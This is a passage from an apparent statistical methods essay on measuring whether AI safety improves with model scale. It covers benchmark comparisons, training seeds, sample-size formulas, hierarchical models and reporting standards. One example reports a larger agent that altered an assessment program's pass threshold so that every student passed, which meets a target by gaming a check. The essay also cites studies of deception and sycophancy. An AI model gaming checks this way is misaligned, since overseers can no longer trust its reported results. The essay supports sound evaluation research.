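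Yet a line through the three PaLM models isn't significant. If the increases are in percentage points, the slope is about 15 points per step, with a 95 percent interval from −21 to +51. It is more informative to estimate how much random variation in training could produce the result. For chance to explain a total rise of 30 points, models trained by the same recipe would typically have to score about 11 points from their average. That seems like a lot, but checking it would require more than one model of each size.

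### The constraint-violation benchmark

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested whether agents break ethical, legal or safety rules to reach a performance target. The benchmark has 40 scenarios, each in two versions. One version demands the target, and the other only makes it attractive. They published it in December 2025 and later revised it with newer models and a panel of four language models as graders. The revised version compares a smaller and a larger model in each of two families:

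| Pair | Runs | Same verdict | Became unsafe | Became safe | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20B to 120B | 80 | 66 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3.6, 27B to Max-Preview | 80 | 66 | 1 | 13 | 0.002 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test on the 14 runs in each pair where the two models differ. For gpt-oss, the larger model's unsafe rate was 7.5 points higher (interval −1.5 to +16.5), but the split of 10 to 4 isn't significant, so the data don't establish that the larger model is less safe. For Qwen3.6, the larger model's unsafe rate was 15 points lower (interval −24 to −6).

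These calculations treat the 80 runs as independent, but the two versions of a scenario share the same files and temptation. In the worst case, the 13 Qwen3.6 improvements come from only seven scenarios while an eighth gets worse, which raises the p-value to 0.07. Each model also attempted each version only once.

Li, Fung and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't consistently make models safer or less safe. The counts do support a difference between the families. If size had the same effect in both, splits as different as 10 to 4 in gpt-oss and 1 to 13 in Qwen3.6 would arise by chance only about once in 800 studies. But the counts don't show that size makes any model less safe, because it could help in Qwen3.6 and make no difference in gpt-oss. If the true split for gpt-oss is 10 to 4, detecting the effect with 80 percent power would take about 40 runs with differing verdicts, which means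 about 230 runs in total.

The original version gave a similar split for the same gpt-oss models, with 11 runs becoming unsafe and 4 becoming safe. Both versions use largely the same scenarios, so this isn't independent confirmation. The original Qwen pair, Qwen3 30B and Qwen3-Max, was from the previous generation and split almost evenly, 11 to 14. So the effect of size may vary between generations of one family, although the change of graders makes the two results harder to compare.

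In individual runs, greater ability can make a model's behaviour either safer or less safe. In one scenario, an agent had to report that at least 85 percent of students had passed an assessment. The smaller gpt-oss model found a pass rate of 71 percent and stopped. The larger one read the program's code, found a setting for the pass mark, and changed it until everyone passed. In another scenario, an agent had to choose tests for a patient with severe abdominal pain while keeping costs low. The smaller Qwen3.6 model left out a scan to meet the cost target, while the larger one recognised a possible surgical emergency and included the scan.

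### Why newer ladders disagree

Across four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) measured unsafe response rates of 6.2 percent at 1 billion parameters, 8.6 at 4 billion, 15.6 at 12 billion and 14.5 at 27 billion. With about 1,770 prompts, the 8.3-point gap between the smallest and largest models has an interval of roughly 6 to 10 points, so the largest model is clearly less safe on this test. The fitted line rises by 2.0 points for each doubling of size, but the interval for that slope runs from −0.5 to +4.6.

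The narrow interval is for a comparison of two particular models, while the wide one also accounts for the somewhat different models Google could have obtained by training the same sizes again.

The measured gap between models also depends on the test. On older fixed benchmarks, the smallest and largest Gemma models differ by only 1.1 points, partly because nearly every model scores well. Deniz and colleagues selected prompts on which models disagree, which makes differences easier to detect but probably makes them larger than they would be on ordinary harmful requests.

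The direction of a safety trend can depend on which model sizes the analyst includes. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) found that safety rose with size in Gemma but fell in four other families. Its Gemma comparison included only the 12 and 27 billion parameter models. The unsafe rate in *SSP-Bench* also fell slightly between those two sizes.

The training method can matter even more. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the same safety data using two methods. Under direct preference optimisation, a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, larger models were much less safe. Under a method that introduces the examples in stages, the models responded harmfully to between 2 and 8 percent of unfamiliar requests at every size. The gap between the methods grew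 from 1.6 percentage points for the smallest model to 13 for the middle one and 29 for the largest. Each model was trained only once with each method, but chance seems unlikely to explain a 29-point gap.

This fits Ganguli and colleagues' finding that the effect of size depended on the training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) similarly found that, without safety training, larger models were sometimes but not always harder to attack. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable trend in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They applied one fine-tuning recipe to five Llama sizes, and undetected deception fell from 34 to 14 percent. It also fell across six Qwen3 sizes.

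Researchers who test released models have less control over how the models were trained. Developers often train small models partly on the outputs of larger ones, so the training method changes with size. A family name can also cover several releases. For example, the Llama models that Deniz and colleagues used to build their benchmark range from 1 to 70 billion parameters but come from versions 3 to 3.2. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models that share a base but had different later training, and found that they often differed more in safety than models from unrelated developers did. A small, unnoticed difference in training could therefore look like an effect of size.

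Few proprietary model families allow comparisons across sizes, and those that do include few models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared Google's larger Gemini Pro with the smaller Gemini Flash on a sycophancy scale where lower is better. In generation 2.5, Pro was worse, scoring 1.94 against Flash's 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53, which the paper describes as a return to larger models being safer. The paper's statistics imply a standard error of about 0.05 for each gap if the groups were similar in size. The 2.5 gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the 3.0 gap is compatible with no difference.

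### Ladders of reasoning effort

Many models let the user choose how long they reason before answering. An evaluator can therefore compare several settings of one model, with no differences in training. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) did this with gpt-oss-120b. Averaged over documents of different lengths, the share of safe responses to harmful requests was 27.0 percent at low effort, 64.6 percent at medium and 80.4 percent at high. Without a long document, the shares were 72, 91 and 92 percent, so nearly all of the improvement came between low and medium effort.

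With three effort settings, the apparent effect of reasoning can also depend on which two are compared. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested agents that move through a simulated environment, with 36 episodes per setting. The collision count for one model, Sol, fell from 36.8 at low effort to 28.2 at medium, then rose to 31.5 at high. Extra reasoning therefore appears to help when high effort is compared with low, but appears to hurt when high is compared with medium. Companies also use the same labels for different amounts of reasoning, so an analyst can't simply average their results at each effort level.

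Higher effort settings may also need more repeated runs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hot Mess of AI* that the longer models reason and act, the more their errors vary from one run to the next. An evaluator who uses the same number of runs at every setting may therefore measure the highest effort settings least precisely.

Testing one model at several reasoning-effort settings measures how extra reasoning affects that model. The results give little basis for predicting the safety of a larger model, because training will have changed more about the larger model than how long it reasons.

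### Training the same model more than once

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, which depend on a starting number called a seed. Runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. With one run per size, an analyst can't separate the effect of size from random variation between runs.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, measured this luck for one kind of failure. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each, and checked whether the models became misaligned on unrelated questions. Five models showed a significant effect with at least one seed. The table gives the loss of alignment on a 10-point scale, compared with a copy trained on secure code. Asterisks mark significant results.

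| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

A study would have found two susceptible models with only the first seed and five with only the second. Among these five, a single result typically differs from the model's average over many seeds by about 0.7 points. Random sampling of the 720 responses per model can account for at most about 0.3 of that, so most of the variation comes from training.

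Schreiber and Goldstein also report a correlation of 0.67 between size and this effect across 13 models, including GPT-4o. The approximate interval is 0.19 to 0.89, and models above 200 billion parameters account for most of the correlation. Two of these large models are versions of the same DeepSeek model, so they are not independent data points.

Repeating all of pre-training takes much more compute. *PolyPythias* (2025) did this for a family of small models, using ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found training largely stable, with some exceptions. This is reassuring about general ability but may not apply to safety. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input won't alter a neural network's answer. These guarantees varied far more between seeds than accuracy did, and by more than most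 reported improvements.

Extra seeds greatly increase the power of a study with few model sizes. With three runs at each of three sizes, a study can detect a fall of about 2.7 times the scatter, instead of 23 times, because nine models give a far better estimate of how much results vary by chance. In the earlier example, with a scatter of 2 points, the smallest detectable fall shrinks from 46 points to about 5.

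Frontier developers rarely have data from repeated training runs, since a full run costs too much to repeat just to measure noise. They could repeat only the safety training, from the same base model, at lower cost. This would miss any variation from pre-training, but it would show whether the difference between two model sizes is larger than the difference between two safety-training runs at the same size.

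### Several families or one long ladder

A long ladder of models gives a precise slope for one family, but a claim about AI models in general also has to allow for differences between families. Suppose the true slopes of different families typically differ from the overall average by 1 point per doubling. An estimate of that average from one family then has a typical error of 1 point, even if that family's slope is measured perfectly. Two short ladders from different families, each with a standard error of 1 point, give the same error when averaged, and six reduce it to about 0.6 points.

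In the constraint-violation benchmark's comparison of older and newer models, the unsafe rate rose in four product families and fell in five. It rose by 23 points for Grok and fell by 12 for Gemini Pro, so looking at only one family can be misleading. Only two of the nine intervals exclude zero, both for increases. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found similarly inconsistent changes in deception when developers updated their models.

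By contrast, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that, in all five model lineages they studied, base models seldom dropped a stated answer when a user objected, while every model with later training did. All five lineages would agree by chance about one time in 16. Agreement among six would be statistically significant even if no single lineage's result were.

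Agreement among model families is weaker evidence if the families share training data, if one was trained on another's outputs, or if a single biased grader scored them all. It also provides little evidence if the researchers tested ten families and reported only the six that agreed. For a developer predicting its own next model, a long series of its own models, built with the recipe it plans to use, is more relevant than six short series from other companies.

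## Sample sizes and reporting that would support a trend

An analyst planning a safety trend has to decide how many models to test and how many prompts to give each one. One formula covers both decisions:

variance of the slope = (τ² + σ²/m) / (n × s²)

Here τ is the between-model variation, or how far equally capable models typically fall from the line. The variance of a single prompt's result is σ², which equals p(1 − p) for a failure rate p. The panel has n models, each answering m independent prompts, and s is the standard deviation of the models' capability scores. Adding prompts shrinks only σ²/m, while adding models shrinks the whole variance.

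### A worked design

Suppose failure rates average about 5 percent and fall by 2 points for each standard deviation of capability, while equally capable models typically lie 4 points from the line. In squared percentage points, τ² is 16 and σ² is 475. The number of models needed for 80 percent power on a two-sided test is

n = 7.85 × (τ² + σ²/m) / b²

where b is the slope per standard deviation of capability. With 100 prompts per model, the bracket is 16 + 4.75 and the study needs 41 models. With 1,000 prompts it needs 33. With unlimited prompts the formula gives 31.4, so no amount of testing would make 31 models enough. These figures are slightly too low because they treat the scatter as known. Using the t distribution raises them to about 43, 35 and 34.

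Changing one assumption at a time gives these numbers of models, again from the simple formula:

| Assumption changed | 100 prompts each | 1,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 33 |
| Slope of 1 point | 163 | 130 |
| Slope of 4 points | 11 | 9 |
| Scatter of 2 points | 18 | 9 |
| Scatter of 8 points | 135 | 127 |
| Failure rate of 20 percent | 63 | 35 |
| Power of 90 percent | 55 | 44 |

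The slope and the scatter matter most, and the analyst knows least about them before the study. A scatter of 4 points is optimistic for many tests. Scores on the misalignment test in *Safety, or Just Capability?* had a standard deviation of 26 points between models. Detecting a slope of 2 points on that test would take about 1,300 models, far more than anyone could test, so only much larger effects are worth looking for on tests like it.

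Published rules of thumb set lower minimums for the number of models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* cites advice to use at least ten when comparing benchmarks, and *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* recommends at least 15 to 20 for future correlations. In the example, with 1,000 prompts per model, a study of ten models could detect a slope of about 4 points per standard deviation, and a study of 20 could detect a slope of about 2.7. Twenty is a sensible minimum for finding strong trends, but a slope of 2 points would still be quite possible after a null result from 20 models.

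Even a very large test can leave a question about models unanswered if it covers only a few of them. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) collected 60,112 scored responses from six models on four safety benchmarks, with each model answering directly and through three kinds of agent software. The paper also estimates the reliability of a composite safety score, meaning the share of its variation that reflects consistent differences between models. For the five models with complete data, the estimate was 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.88, so the composite might be useless or very good.

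### What counts as a prompt

The formula assumes independent prompts, and many tests have far fewer of them than their size suggests. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, has 100 question templates with 20 versions of each. One model's score in one language has a standard error of 2.29 points. Going from 10 to 20 versions per template reduced this error by only 3 percent, and unlimited versions would reduce it by at most another 3.4 percent. Halving the error would take about 400 templates. An analyst using a test like this should therefore set m close to 100, not 2,000.

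Sometimes nobody knows which prompts are related. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, automatically group prompts with similar meanings and then account for the grouping in the analysis. On tests of resistance to attacks, this reduced the average error by 4 to 73 percent.

*Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, reports that agents' scores often vary more between repeated evaluations than independent pass-or-fail results would. If the true variance in the worked design were twice σ², the study would need 51 models with 100 prompts each, but only 34 with 1,000 prompts each. A pilot that repeats the whole test on one or two models would show whether the study needs to allow for this extra variance.

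### More models or more prompts

In the worked design, 41 models with 100 prompts each require 4,100 runs, while 33 models with 1,000 prompts each require 33,000. If each run is an agent task costing $200, the plans cost $820,000 and $6.6 million. If each run is a short question costing one cent, they cost $41 and $330, and the analyst's time matters much more than the computing bill.

Adding a model also has a fixed cost for access, setup and checking its outputs. For a given budget, the slope is most precise when

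m = √((σ² / τ²) × (cost of adding a model / cost of a prompt))

If adding a model costs as much as running 400 prompts, the best choice in the example is about 109 prompts per model. The budget for a test with 1,000 prompts per model would then be better spent on testing more models with fewer prompts each, if more models are available. This applies only to estimating the trend, and finding out whether one particular model is safer than another still requires the larger test.

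### When only five models exist

With five models and 1,000 prompts each, an analyst could detect a fall in failure rate of about 22 percentage points from the least to the most capable model. A straight line can't fall that far without going below zero when the average failure rate is 5 percent, so the analyst has to change the set of models or the question.

If including older and smaller models doubles the standard deviation of capability and the relation between capability and safety stays the same, the required number of models drops from 33 to 9. Choosing half the models from each end of the capability range also helps. Their capability scores would have three times the variance of evenly spaced ones, so a third as many models would be enough. But without models in the middle of the range, a study can't detect a curve. Weak models may also avoid harm only because they are incompetent,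 and older ones had different safety training, so a slope fitted across all of them may not describe frontier models.

Testing several sizes from each model family can reduce the number of models needed, if the sizes within a family were trained similarly. Suppose each family has three sizes, one standard deviation of capability apart, and each model lies about 1.3 points from its family's line. If the slopes of different families typically differ by 1 point, about seven families, or 21 models instead of 35, would be enough to detect an average slope of 2 points. If the slopes differ by 3 points, about 22 families, or 66 models, would be needed. The analyst needs evidence that families have similar slopes before relying on this design, and the recent ones differ quite a lot.

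Often the most useful change is to ask a narrower question, such as whether a new model is safer than its predecessor on a particular test. If the new model's true failure rate is 3 percent and its predecessor's is 7 percent, a test with about 460 prompts per model has 80 percent power to detect the improvement. Five frontier models can support this kind of comparison, but not the broader claim that models become safer as they become more capable. The analyst can still show all five on a chart without a trend line.

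### Hierarchical models

Most analyses of a trend work in two stages. They average each model's results and then fit a line through the averages, which throws away information about how precise each average is. A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel or mixed model, fits all the individual results at once:

log odds of failure = a + b × capability + developer + model + prompt + (model × prompt)

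The developer term raises or lowers the line for all of one developer's models. The model term is the remaining difference between a model and the line. The prompt term covers prompts that are hard for every model, and the last term covers prompts that are unusually hard for a particular model. Each run is then a weighted coin flip with the resulting probability, which accounts for random sampling.

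The analysis estimates these effects together. It assumes that the developer effects come from one bell curve centred on zero, the model effects from another, and so on, and it estimates the width of each curve. The widths show where the uncertainty comes from. If the model curve is wide and the prompt curve is narrow, the analyst needs more models. Each model has to answer at least some prompts more than once so that the analyst can separate the last term from run noise.

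Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, applied mixed models of this kind to 22 frontier models on three capability benchmarks. NIST, which published the report, calls mixed modelling "one promising approach" to evaluation statistics. In many cases the mixed models gave narrower intervals than simpler methods, but required more assumptions. They also showed differences that average scores do not. According to NIST's summary, a set of models scored roughly 83 percent on both a table-reading task and a logical fallacy task. Results on the table task varied more from question to question, so it would benefit more from extra questions. Results on the fallacy task varied more between repeated attempts at the same question, so it would benefit more from extra runs.

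HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, does the same kind of analysis with Bayesian methods, and the institute provides free software for it. One of its examples has 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with estimated accuracies of 47 percent on coding and 84 percent on reasoning. A plain average of all the answers would be about 78 percent, because most of them are about reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is about midway between the two accuracies. Similarly, in a safety test with 900 jailbreak prompts and 100 deception scenarios, a plain average would mostly reflect the jailbreak results.

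*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares a hierarchical model with simple intervals and two kinds of resampling. On an agent benchmark, when the amount of data changed, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning changed a quarter as much as those from resampling whole clusters. This is encouraging for expensive tests with few runs, but a stable estimate isn't necessarily accurate, since a strong prior assumption also keeps an estimate from moving.

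### Partial pooling and the prior

A hierarchical model adjusts each model's measured failure rate towards the trend line, which statisticians call partial pooling. In a simplified version that works directly with percentages, the adjusted rate is

w × measured rate + (1 − w) × rate predicted by the line

where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/m). Suppose the line predicts 5 percent for a model and the test measures 12 percent on 100 prompts. If τ is 4 points, w is 0.77 and the adjusted rate is 10.4 percent. If τ is only 1 point, w is 0.17 and the adjusted rate is 6.2 percent, because the analysis now attributes most of the excess to an unlucky batch of prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a τ of 4 points, the adjusted rate would be 11.8 percent, almost the measured value.

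The result therefore depends on the scatter, τ, which a small panel estimates very imprecisely. With 40 models, a 95 percent interval for τ runs from about 0.8 to 1.3 times the estimate, and with five, from about 0.6 to 3.7 times. A Bayesian analysis adds information through a prior, a probability distribution for τ that the analyst chooses before seeing the data.

Suppose five models, each tested on 1,000 prompts, have an average failure rate of 5 percent, a slope of −2 points per standard deviation of capability and a scatter of 2 points. The ordinary t interval for the slope runs from −4.8 to +0.8. Two analysts fit Bayesian models to the same data and assume nothing about the slope in advance. They differ only in their priors for τ. Both priors are half-normal, meaning the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero.

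| Prior for τ | 95% interval for the slope | Probability that the true slope is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly below 2 points | −3.5 to −0.5 | about 1% |
| Almost certainly below 10 points | −5.0 to +1.0 | about 6% |

The first analyst would report a clear decline and the second an uncertain one, although they have the same data and both calculated correctly. With 40 models, their intervals would be nearly identical.

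Copying a prior from a worked example is risky. In the coding and reasoning example, Luettgau and colleagues used a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 log odds for the spread between domains. That makes a spread above 0.2 very unlikely, yet the two domains were about 1.8 apart. The prior did little harm because each domain had more than a thousand answers, enough to outweigh it. If the same prior were used for differences between models with failure rates near 5 percent, it would imply that equally capable models almost never lie more than one or two percentage points from the trend line. Real panels vary far more than that, so the interval for the slope would be much too narrow.

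Luettgau and colleagues respond to the common objection that priors are subjective by noting that analysts state them openly, so others can criticise them. They also recommend simulating data from the prior alone to check that it looks reasonable. For a safety trend, the simulated panels should vary about as much as the published surveys do. This check is not conclusive, because surveys of different behaviours vary by very different amounts.

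Some statisticians avoid priors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a software package for small evaluations, accepts that Bayesian methods have advantages in small studies but uses conventional intervals. The t interval is also a reasonable choice for five models. An analyst who prefers a Bayesian interval should report it under at least one narrow and one wide prior.

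### Showing that safety has not worsened

Developers may want to claim only that a new model is no less safe than the old one. A non-significant difference doesn't establish this, because the data may still be consistent with a large increase in unsafe behavior, as they were for the two gpt-oss models in the constraint-violation benchmark.

An equivalence test assumes that a change large enough to matter has occurred unless the data show otherwise. The analyst first chooses a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter. The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one against an increase larger than the margin and one against a decrease larger than the margin. Both succeed at the 5 percent level if the 90 percent interval for the change lies entirely inside the margin. A claim that safety hasn't worsened needs only the test against an increase in the failure rate, which statisticians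 call a non-inferiority test. It succeeds if the upper end of the 90 percent interval for the change in the failure rate is below the margin.

If two models both fail 5 percent of the time and the margin is 2 points, each needs about 1,470 separate prompts for an 80 percent chance of passing. A margin of 1 point takes four times as many. The same test works for a slope. Suppose the true slope is zero in the worked design with 1,000 prompts per model. Ruling out an increase of 2 points per standard deviation of capability then takes about 26 models, and ruling out 1 point takes about 102. If failure rates are falling by 2 points per standard deviation, ruling out a rise of 1 point takes about 12 models, plus two or three more to allow for the uncertain scatter.

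Gringras used a 2-point equivalence margin, set in advance as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. One comparison added a second copy of the model to criticise the first copy's answers. This reduced measured safety by an average of 0.8 points over the four benchmarks, a change that was statistically significant but within the margin. However, the average combined a fall of 7.6 points on a test of social bias with rises of 4.1 on truthfulness and 2.1 on resisting flattery. Across all three kinds of agent software, only 4 of the 12 single-benchmark results were equivalent. A developer who claims that safety has not worsened should therefore test each kind of behaviour separately.

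The margin also has to suit the failure rate. A 2-point margin allows a rise from 30 to 31.9 percent, but it also allows a rise from 0.5 to 2.4 percent, which is nearly a fivefold increase. For rare failures, a ratio is a better margin, such as no more than 1.5 times the old rate.

Since people will disagree about margins, an analyst can report the smallest margin the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether models can report on their own internal processing, does this, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* takes a similar approach. For example, a developer might write that the data rule out an increase of more than 3.1 points, leaving readers to decide whether that is reassuring.

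In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues suggest a different rule, which treats two models as equivalent when the narrower of their intervals lies completely inside the wider one. This is unsafe for a safety claim because less data on the model with the wider interval makes equivalence easier to declare. Suppose one model fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts and another on 2 of 20. Their intervals run from about 4 to 6 percent and from about 2 to 28 percent, so the models count as equivalent even though the second could easily fail three times as often. The HiBayES software can also calculate the probability that the difference between the models is within a stated margin, which is a much better basis for the claim.

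### How often evaluations report uncertainty

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers capability benchmarks as well as safety ones. Its papers came from leading conferences up to 2024, so practice may have improved since.

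In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 94 percent included an acknowledgment of uncertainty, usually a disclaimer. Failure rates typically appeared without intervals. Some researchers reported repeated runs or tried different wordings, but most of the effort went into checking the reliability of graders. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative, but the two reviews together suggest that researchers mention uncertainty far more often than they measure it.

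In their review, Bean and colleagues ask benchmark creators to report the sample size, justify its statistical power and give uncertainty estimates for all main scores. Yu and colleagues' review asks for exact records of model versions, settings, prompts and graders. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide on the same subject and invited comments until the end of March 2026. These recommendations mostly concern measuring individual models. Reporting a trend also requires information about the panel of models, because a study could give an accurate interval for each of five failure rates without giving the uncertainty of the line fitted to them.

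Some studies outside safety already report sample size and uncertainty well. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tests whether more capable models make worse forecasts. One of its tests has 9,240 scores from 28 models on about 330 questions, but its intervals come from resampling the 28 models. For families with ten or fewer models, it counts all possible orderings instead of approximating. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) tested 79 models, calculated which correlations a panel of that size could detect, and reports that some would be too small to detect.

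### A minimum report

A report of a safety trend should include at least the following:

- every model the analyst considered, and the reason for leaving any out
- the exact version of each model, the date of testing, and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort
- the number of independent prompts, wordings of each prompt and runs of each wording
- the grader's version and instructions, with its measured error on each model's responses
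- the result of every run on every prompt
- the slope, with an interval that treats models as the sample
- a prediction interval for the next model
- the slope without each model in turn, and without each developer in turn
- the smallest slope that the study had 80 percent power to detect
- the other safety measures, capability scores and panels that the analyst tried

The first item matters because exclusions can depend on capability. A weak model that never produces valid output is left off the chart, which may change the slope. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports this well. It lists which models completed each test and gives the rule for valid output, so readers can see why a correlation covers 18 models in one place and 21 in another.

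Recording the exact model version that produced each response prevents results from being attributed to the wrong model. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses that should have come from Gemini 3 Pro because the service had answered with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Reasoning settings can matter even more than temperature. *A Calibrated Instrument* trained a small Qwen model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, the model gave the aligned answer to questions about self-interest 1.2 points less often than a copy trained on good advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. A trend that mixes the two settings could therefore reflect the settings more than differences between the models.

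Messing distinguishes errors that averaging reduces from the effects of analysts' choices, which it doesn't reduce. Within one study, averaging over more prompts, wordings and runs reduces the error they introduce. The temperature and scoring method stay fixed throughout, so the analyst has to repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices and report how much the slope changes.

Results for individual prompts let other people check all of this, make paired comparisons and recompute the slope with different exclusions. Sharing them takes little work, because the software from Chandrahas needs only a table with columns for the prompt identifier, model, score and repeated runs. The table can use codes in place of the prompt text if developers worry that future models would train on published prompts.

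The analyst should also read some of the responses, because scores alone won't reveal every mistake. In one of Gringras's side experiments, two kinds of agent software appeared to differ by 48 points on a factual test. The scoring program had read the word "I" at the start of longer replies as a multiple-choice answer. Fixing this reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras's main check, which repeats the analysis under many assumptions, had not caught the error.

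Refitting a trend with each model left out in turn takes almost no effort and shows whether the trend depends on a single point. *STAMP* (2026), a study of how well image models perform on unfamiliar data, found that leaving out any one model changed no correlation by more than 0.026. This stability is expected, because the correlations were all above 0.84 and were based on 27 or 44 models. A trend fitted to five language models will seldom be as stable. Even if it is, the evidence is still weak, because the remaining models may share the developer or training method that produced the trend.

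### Decisions that cannot wait

AISI tested just over 30 systems in two years, so a panel of 41 models would take almost three years to collect at that rate. By then, developers would have changed their safety training, and the oldest results might have little relevance to new models. A precise general trend may therefore never be available for frontier models alone.

This is a strong argument against basing decisions on a trend, but it does little to justify trusting one fitted to five models. Many urgent decisions don't need a trend. A company deciding whether to release a model can test that model, compare it with the last one and put an upper limit on its failure rate. A few thousand prompts or fewer are enough for this unless the failures are rare. The company will usually learn more from testing its model on hundreds of prompts from an unfamiliar setting than from a trend line fitted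 to its competitors' models.

Planning for models that don't exist yet is harder, since the trend may be some of the only evidence available. The planner should use the whole range of the forecast instead of asking whether the slope is significant. In the five-model example with a slope of −2, the line predicts a failure rate of about 1 percent for the next model at the same spacing, but the 95 percent prediction interval reaches about 10 percent. It makes sense to prepare for 10 percent if the effort is small compared with the harm from being unprepared. If preparing would take a very large effort, the planner might accept more risk, and should say so.

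Yu and colleagues suggest borrowing safety factors from engineering, where designers build a structure to carry several times its expected load. An evaluator could multiply a measured failure rate by such a factor to allow for unfamiliar uses and behaviour that the test missed. The idea is sensible, but there is little evidence for how large the factor should be.

How long to wait for more models also depends on whether a missed deterioration or a false alarm is worse. The conventional 80 percent power leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a real deterioration of the planned size. For a warning system, 90 percent power would be safer, but the worked design would then need 55 models instead of 41. If more false alarms are acceptable, testing only for deterioration at the 20 percent significance level, with 80 percent power, would take about 15 models with 100 prompts each. A false alarm might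 lead to a few weeks of extra testing, which could be worth accepting for a much earlier warning.

Evaluators can also make future trend estimates more reliable without delaying anything now. They can agree on a fixed set of prompts and a capability score, keep the same grader available, and publish each new model's results in the same format. Developers can keep old models accessible so evaluators can run improved tests on them later. Each new release then adds a data point collected under rules that evaluators chose before seeing the results.
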